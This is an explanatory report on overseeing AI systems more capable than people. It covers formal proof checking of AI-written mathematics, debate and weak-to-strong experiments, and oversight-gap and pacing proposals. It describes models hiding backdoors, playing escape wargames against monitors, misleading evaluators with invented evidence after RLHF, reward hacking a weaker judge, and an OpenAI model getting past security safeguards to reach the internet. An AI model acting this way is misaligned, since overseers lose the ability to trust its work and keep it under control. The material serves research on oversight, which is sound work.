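People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Some of Lean's conventions can surprise a newcomer. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, and so on) so that 3 − 5 is 0, which means a formula can look right and mean something else. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof could prove an easier theorem than the one people wanted, by accident or on purpose. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so an expert who reads only the statement and its definitions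 still saves a lot of work.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper published with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since setting x = 0 gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the model to turn this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted, but the written argument was still wrong.

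Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's most famous result, a solution announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. One of the paper's estimates limits the size of a function using four additional derivatives of another, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five. Another estimate differs in both its form and its proof. They explain that a model that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its proof does not need to follow the paper, and is more likely to succeed by departing from it if the paper is wrong.

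They don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. The Hindustan Times reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does prove the result, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Still, the mismatch matters to anyone who reads the paper to understand the result or to use one of its estimates elsewhere. An overseer could likewise make the mistake of trusting a system's explanation of a plan because a machine had verified its conclusion.

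The results without Lean proofs depend on human review, which has barely begun. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the error was in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI warned that some unformalised results could contain mistakes, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The independent group of mathematicians it consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

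In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42 per cent. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is an expert's guess, which nobody can test until people have checked many more of the papers. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

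Many of the papers are hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it if he were a journal editor. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the results, and it called at least one of the best-known a serious hallucination. Without a formal proof or a patient expert, she couldn't tell whether the older model had found a real error or had failed to follow a correct argument.

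Formalisation may catch up with AI-generated proofs. According to Mint, OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it, which added only about a fifth to the time. But outsiders can't check a proof that a company hasn't released. OpenAI says its model has also proved that the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, have a sound mathematical basis. In early November, a committee of five physicists was still deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI had not released.

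### Where checking is hard

A proof checker can't verify most of what overseers want to know, because it has no formal statement. Suppose an AI system recommends a new fertiliser and says it won't damage the soil over the next 40 years. A farmer can try it on one field, and scientists can study how it breaks down, but some kinds of damage might take decades to appear. Two AI systems could debate the question until they reached a single disputed claim about soil bacteria, but the judge couldn't settle that claim if nobody had run the relevant experiment.

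Two well-informed people can disagree about a question of value without either having made a mistake in reasoning, as when a town has to choose between a factory's jobs and a quiet river. A debate could help by bringing out consequences that residents had overlooked. But debate treats the judge's decision as the standard for a right answer, so it can't show that the judge cares about the wrong things.

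Claims about what a system knows or intends are harder still to check. Barnes and Christiano want models to "honestly tell us everything they know", so that a model that recommends a plan because of some consequence also tells people about that consequence. In a 2021 report, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting models to do this *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery, and people watch the diamond through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system might work out that the diamond is gone while the people watching see nothing wrong.

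Developers could train the system to answer questions about the vault by rewarding right answers. But the system could earn the reward either by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. These answers differ only when people are mistaken, and then the developers would reward the wrong one. The graph test doesn't have this problem, because the checker tossed the coin and already knows the right answer, but nobody has a similar secret answer to the question of whether a system means to betray its overseer.

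John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that people overestimate how often checking is easier than doing. They may be thinking of NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

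Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't need to check every possible program. If a contractor delivers one that might run forever, the overseer can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Overseers can insist on work that is easy to check in many other areas too, although they lose any benefits that only harder-to-check work could provide.

Wentworth's stronger point concerns opponents who try to deceive the checker. He thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that somebody else's software is secure, because the checker has to rule out every weakness while an attacker needs to hide only one. Reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything. Christiano answered that a reasonable chance of catching fraud is often enough to make delegation work, and that a second AI system could look for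 the hidden weakness and show it to the overseer. His first answer depends on the stakes, because a reasonable chance of detection offers little protection if the first successful deception would be catastrophic.

The two also disagree about whether people can reliably recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. Wentworth cites jury trials, where one lawyer can identify a real hole in the other's case and the jurors still get it wrong. Christiano looked at entries from a contest for programs with deliberately hidden faults, and found the faults fairly easy to recognise once somebody had explained the trick. People wrote those programs, so they are weak evidence about what a much more capable system could hide. A critic who claims to have found a security hole in software can prove it by using the hole to break in, but one who says that a fertiliser will ruin the soil in 40 years has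 no equally quick way to prove it.

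## Experiments with weak overseers and strong systems

Researchers can measure how often a weaker judge recognises a flaw that someone else has pointed out, at least when they already know the right answer. These experiments are part of *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer is usually a small AI model, because models cost less than people and researchers can choose how weak the model is.

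### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer, which wins by catching or stopping the other player, and an overseen system, which wins by getting past the overseer. Fourteen language models played games of this kind against one another. For each game, every model received separate Elo ratings for the two roles, since a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

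The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability. Chatbot Arena is a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one.

They expected skill at a game to rise with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a player is too weak to play at all, like a toddler at chess. On the upper one, a player already does as well as the game allows, like an expert at noughts and crosses. In between, they modelled the rise as a straight line:

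game rating = lower plateau + slope × (general rating − rating where the rise begins)

A 100-point lead in general ability becomes a 100-point lead in the game if the slope is 1, and a 50-point lead if the slope is 0.5.

They tested this on a simple counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and then 16 can't lose. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed both plateaus and the rise between them, with some scatter among the weaker models. On the upper plateau, a far more capable opponent is no harder to beat than one that just knows the winning totals.

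### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly working against them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In debate, the overseer is the judge, who chooses between the two debaters' answers.
- In backdoor code, one model hides a fault in a working program and the overseer inspects the program for it.
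- In wargames, one model plays an AI system that is trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

They used the results to estimate how well *nested oversight* would work, where a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The estimates below are for a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

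| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5 per cent |
| Backdoor code | Both sides improve, overseen systems faster | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, overseen systems hardly do | 9.4 per cent |

Debate's result of 51.7 per cent is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. It is much higher than the results for the other games, but a player who acted at random would almost never win those.

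The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The researchers extended their fitted lines beyond that range and assumed that neither side would reach an upper plateau. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, their online summary of the paper, says that success falls close to zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. Debate is presumably an exception, since in the paper its success rate levels off near 50 per cent.

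In the backdoor code experiments, more capable models produced working faults more often, but those faults were no harder to spot than working faults from less capable models. Even the models that were best at hiding faults got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. The researchers warn that these faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to a person.

The researchers list other limitations too. Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect what users like, so they are an imperfect measure of general ability. The models deceived because the researchers told them to, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. In 12 per cent of the wargames, the narrator introduced the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, who seems to come from a chatbot website, so its rulings may partly reflect the kind of story it tends to produce. The debates used only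 20 questions from each of four question sets, and on one of those sets more capable judges did hardly any better. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

### When splitting the gap helps

Nested oversight divides one large gap into several small ones, but every step has to succeed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the overseer's *edge*, meaning how far ahead the overseer's role would be in the game if both players had the same general ability. If both roles have a slope of 1, the formula in Engels and colleagues' paper comes to

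chance that the chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − E)/400))]ⁿ

where G is the total gap in general ability, *n* is the number of steps and E is the overseer's edge, with both G and E in rating points.

Suppose G is 400 and the overseer has no advantage, so the whole gap carries over into the game. A single step then succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both have to succeed, so the chain works only 6 per cent of the time (0.24²).

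Suppose the task gives the overseer an edge of 400 points. A single step is then an even contest and succeeds half the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time.

| Overseer's edge | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 per cent | 5.8 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| 174 points | 21.4 per cent | 21.4 per cent | 13.4 per cent |
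| 400 points | 50.0 per cent | 57.7 per cent | 52.0 per cent |
| 800 points | 90.9 per cent | 94.0 per cent | 93.2 per cent |

For a 400-point gap, two steps work better than one only if the overseer's advantage is more than about 174 points. Splitting the gap helps only when the task favours the overseer, and even then by only a few percentage points in these examples. Adding steps eventually does harm, because each is another chance to fail. Long chains work best when the gap is very wide and the task strongly favours the overseer. At the extreme, the formula gives an optimum of about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points.

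Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. If two steps each succeed 76 per cent of the time, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 52 per cent, if the steps never fail together, to 76 per cent, if they always do. Shared blind spots between AI models could also lower the success rate of each step.

A company would have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of systems. Engels and colleagues work out how long it would take for the chance of having kept control to fall to one half, if any failure were permanent:

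number of generations = log(1/2) / log(1 − chance of failure each time)

If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the cumulative chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 generations, or about 34 years if a new one arrives every six months. With a 10 per cent chance, it takes a little over three years. For comparison, the researchers cite a US safety standard for nuclear reactors that requires the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

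The calculation assumes that any system that loses the game is safe to use as the next overseer. In practice, catching a hidden fault doesn't make the system that hid it trustworthy. Developers would still have to train that system using a weaker overseer.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on answers from a weak one, mistakes included, to see whether it would copy the mistakes or do better than its teacher. They measured the result as the share of the gap that the student recovered:

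share recovered = (student − teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − teacher)

For example, if the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75, and a strong model trained on correct answers 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. It typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct answers. Rewarding GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers when the weaker model disagreed raised this to nearly 80 per cent. But ordinary training recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. That task is the closest of the three kinds tested to judging whether people would approve of what a system does.

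Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why a superhuman system might be harder to train this way. First, it might be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so more likely to copy them. Second, GPT-4's training data already included a lot of human writing about the tasks, so the weak teacher may only have had to draw out what GPT-4 had already learned. A superhuman system would not have that advantage on questions no person can solve, because nobody has written down correct answers to them.

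Later work has improved the method and identified some of its limits. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes a way to get cleaner training examples from the weak model and reports consistently better results than earlier methods. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a separate classifier to estimate whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. If so, the strong model learns from its own answer instead of the weak model's. A classifier trained on one set of science questions carried over to some extent to other subjects, including mathematics, and to other difficulty levels. This transfer matters because overseers would have to rely on such a classifier for questions whose answers they couldn't check.

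Theoretical work is less encouraging. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple neural network teaching a more complex one. With plenty of data, the student corrected some of its teacher's mistakes early on, but longer training could make it worse again. Developers would therefore need to know when to stop, which is hard without correct answers to check against. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines three strategies, including brief training on the weak model's answers, and finds that none is guaranteed to reach the right answer within its framework, even with unlimited data. It proposes a better method, which it describes as impractical. Both analyses depend on simplified models, so they show how the training can fail but not how often it would fail with a large language model.

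### Debates in front of a weaker judge

Developers could help a weak teacher make fewer mistakes instead of tolerating them. For example, they could have two strong models debate in front of it. According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), earlier experiments mostly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a randomly chosen answer and nobody argues against it.

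The most favourable early result came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Two models debated a question about a short story that they could read but the judge couldn't. With the debate, AI judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent for judges who had only the question. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

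Hiding the story creates a gap in information more than in ability, since any judge could have answered most of the questions after reading it for half an hour. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which also covered mathematics, coding and logic, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the judge see everything the debaters saw on some tasks. Debate still beat consultancy, but on those tasks it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

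In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates the successes from the failures. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones, compared with when the judge heard only the proposer's defence.

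| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Improvement with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5 and 28.8 per cent | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 and 12.5 per cent | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 and 65.2 per cent | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 and 59.0 per cent | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2 and 52.0 per cent | −0.2 points |

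The last two results could easily be chance. Debate helped two of the judges that were furthest behind, so a large gap in problem-solving ability did not by itself make debate fail. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism before accepting it. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

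Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected barely changed. A single criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

All of these judges were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it at about 50 per cent.

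That is still only 7.6 points better than guessing between two answers. The judges started well below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by nearly 9 points if the debate had just made them doubt their beliefs and guess. The percentages imply that only about 92 people were in this part of the experiment.

An overseer could improve on these figures by acting only on confident judgments. Three-quarters of the human judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting them discuss the debate did not raise it further.

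The AI judges' results varied much more. With no special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Panels of seven AI judges were no better than panels of three. When Carro and colleagues told the judges to discuss the question, a lone judge with the right answer usually switched answers more readily than a lone judge with the wrong one. The opposite happened in panels that mixed different models. However, the researchers had put the wrong beliefs in these panels into the judges' instructions, so some judges may have been following instructions instead of weighing the arguments.

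### Training on human approval

In the debates, the strong model tried to persuade the judge but usually hadn't been trained to do so. Companies do, in effect, train their models to persuade people when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, build an automatic scorer that predicts such ratings, and train the model to score well. If people sometimes approve of convincing wrong answers, the model may learn to give more of them.

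In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked two groups of paid evaluators to judge a model's work from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it.

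| Task and scorer | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work that they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general scorer | 9.4 points | 40.8 to 48.2 per cent | 46.7 to 70.2 per cent |
| Questions, scorer for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9 to 58.5 per cent | 41.0 to 65.1 per cent |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3 to 45.7 per cent | 29.6 to 47.9 per cent |

Training hardly improved the correctness of the models' answers. On the task in the second row, evaluators did worse after it than if they had guessed. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that was nearly perfect at recognising sabotage that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it was hardly better than chance on the faults that arose in this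 experiment.

The time limit probably contributed to the evaluators' errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which a typical reader would take about 15 minutes to read. With more time, people might have rejected many of the wrong answers, so the capability gap was a matter of degree.

The study also has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the study's code and found that the model in training was given only about the first 500 tokens of each passage, too little to work out the answer to 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The scorer was given none of the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right, and the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

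Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general scorer, full passages and a newer model. The share of correct answers rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer lost accuracy as it gained approval. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and none of the tests with people. They report that the original study's first author defended the limited information as part of the design, because the human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the whole story either.

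The human results still show that people in a hurry approve more wrong answers from a model that has learned to get high scores from a badly informed scorer. The results are much weaker evidence that normal training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues think the danger is plausible, especially with future models.

A more recent experiment had no missing passages. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. Its reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether each solution was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. As training continued, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct solutions began to fall. The model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers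 call *reward hacking*.

They then also trained the model as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the model solved 74.7 per cent of new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two results. The model's accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important, because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

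The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it soon won almost every case because the judge was swayed by length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, although a critic with so few words can't always explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate would probably lead to reward hacking unless developers add restrictions like this one. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

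### How wide the tested gaps were

None of these experiments tested a gap far beyond the human range. In the games, the largest gap between two models was 274 rating points, which means users would prefer the weaker model's answers about 17 per cent of the time. Chess ratings use a different scale, but the best engine of 2020 led Carlsen by more than twice as many points. In the experiment with mathematics problems, the judge could solve 67 per cent by itself and the trained model could solve about 75 per cent. The widest gap in Elasky and colleagues' study was between scores of 12.5 and 62.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the average person scores 60 per cent.

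Researchers choose tasks with known answers so that they can grade the overseer's judgments. One common design, called *sandwiching*, uses a model that knows more than the people overseeing it but less than a group of experts, who grade the results. This design can only test capability gaps small enough for human experts to check the results.

The two-plateau curve shows why extending the results to a much larger gap is risky. Each new generation of systems will be harder to oversee than the straight lines predict if overseers reach their upper plateau while the systems are still improving, and easier if the systems level off first. Engels and colleagues saw both plateaus clearly only in the counting game.

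## What the size of the gap implies for the design of oversight

AI companies can't wait for experiments on larger capability gaps, because they are already using their systems to help build stronger ones. They have to decide now how much of that work people should check, even though no one knows yet which methods of checking will keep working as the gap grows.

### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to tell whether people are keeping up. Their central quantity is the *oversight gap*:

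oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

AI systems now write code and help to run experiments in AI research and development. Under one definition, people have oversight of this work to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing code for errors.

An oversight gap is different from a capability gap. If a company uses a highly capable AI system only to write birthday poems, the capability gap is large but there is hardly any oversight gap, because little can go wrong. The oversight gap can also be large when the capability gap is small, as when a company lets a mediocre system change its payment software without review. Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its *oversight capacity*, meaning the expertise, staff and tools it could use. A company may leave some of that capacity unused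 to save money or through negligence.

Automating AI research can change both how much oversight is needed and how much a company can provide. AI systems produce more work that needs review, and if they speed up progress, each new model may bring a bigger jump in capability, so the decision to train it may need more care. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that helps them spot errors. But AI agents leave fuller records than human researchers do, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Agents that take over routine coding also give people more time to review, although companies may use that time to make their models more capable.

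The oversight gap has no natural unit, and people disagree about how much delay and expense a given amount of safety is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether the need for oversight is rising or falling rather than at its absolute level. They propose 14 measures. In one, a company would compare how often AI-written code or analysis turned out to be defective when people had reviewed it closely and when they had barely looked at it. In another, it would tell an AI system to sabotage research in a test environment and record how often the company's safeguards caught the attempt.

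Both measures could mislead a company when the capability gap is large. The company can count only the defects that somebody eventually recognises, so a system whose errors were too subtle for anyone to notice would have an excellent record. The sabotage test shows how well the safeguards catch a system that has been told to attempt sabotage, but not whether the system would attempt it unprompted. A list of what AI systems may do without human approval is more dependable, because the company can write it without judging the quality of their work. The list shows how much the company relies on its systems, though not whether that reliance is justified.

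### Slowing development

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, find three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and being able to slow down is a good way to reduce the risk. They warn against deciding lightly to slow AI, which could bring benefits such as new cures. They recommend preparing now, with policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

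In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, which he attributed mainly to its growing ability to help build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

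Amodei thinks slowing AI development would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak then to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument assumes that lessons from present models will apply to much stronger ones. If a later gap between AI and people is a difference in kind, methods that researchers developed on smaller gaps might fail, and the extra time would reduce the risk less than he hopes.

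In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called this a substantial delay, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of Anthropic's lead over Chinese models. The company's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, which suggests that the delay didn't worry investors.

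A single delay doesn't change the underlying rate of improvement. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. To return to the earlier pace through delays alone, Anthropic would have to pause development for half of every year. A six-week delay each year would slow it by only about 12 per cent.

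OpenAI, too, delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It also shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a release protects the public, but it doesn't narrow the capability gap inside the company, where the model could still help to build its successor. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, thinks companies could hold back new capabilities from the public but that research itself is unlikely to slow.

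A slowdown also helps any competitor that ignores it. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's plan on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of AI chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. The restrictions may protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they give China a reason to distrust the plan.

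### Limiting how far AI gets ahead of people

Slower development still lets the capability gap grow without limit. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits would rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman would apply the limits even to systems with good aims, because they argue that a perfectly aligned system could still end up beyond human control.

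A limit needs a measure. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, in combination with other tests:

perplexity = 1 / (average probability the model gave to each word that came next)

The average here is a geometric mean. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give it 1 in 8, for a perplexity of 8.

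Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports several weaknesses in OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on its own private code. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would enforce it, or any penalty for breaking it.

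Perplexity also describes only the model, but overseers need to know when people can no longer judge its work. People may lose that ability much earlier in chemistry than in contract law. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by proposing that the conditions for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

A limit on capability would also deny people any benefits of more capable systems, such as a treatment that only those systems could find. Altman and Brockman accept this loss in principle, since OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

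### Holding systems to a pace people can follow

Even without a larger capability gap, AI systems can produce more than people can review, as happened at the software company whose 802 developers doubled their output. A company could limit how much its agents submit. Suppose ten reviewers can each carefully read 800 lines of code a day, or 8,000 in total. If the agents could write 80,000, the company would have to give up nine-tenths of that output or leave that much unread. It could instead reserve careful review for changes that could do serious damage, but someone would first have to identify those changes correctly.

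This response assumes that the reviewers only need more time. It works well for gaps of degree, but it does not help a reviewer who could read a change for a month without understanding it. It also has to withstand pressure from managers, who can see the lost output every week but may not see the errors that review prevented.

Some oversight doesn't have to keep pace with individual outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist has to correct a faulty report before anyone treats the patient, while a designer can look at results from many patients and retrain the system if its performance is getting worse. This slower review handles large numbers of outputs well. It suits cases where people can tolerate a few errors before they correct the cause, but not those where the first error could be catastrophic.

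Amodei has proposed making companies wait before they use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the wait would last 60 to 90 days, a regulator could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

If a company had to wait before using each model to help develop the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four, even if training took no time. These waits limit the number of jumps in capability but not their size. The company could also continue its research with an older model in the meantime, and some safety work, such as finding out why a model fails at a task, would help make the next one more capable. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, considers the proposed waits too short and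 says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

### Requiring arguments that people can check

Extra time helps only if overseers have something they can examine. One option is a safety case, like the one DeepMind wrote for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to deploy and also to develop, which would include training a model and using it inside the company.

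A safety case puts the burden of proof on the party that knows more, which is an advantage when the capability gap is large. The developer has to show why the danger from a new model is acceptably small, so the regulator doesn't have to find the danger itself. OpenAI's November proposal would apply the same idea to progress in general by requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and wants regulators to be able to block either step.

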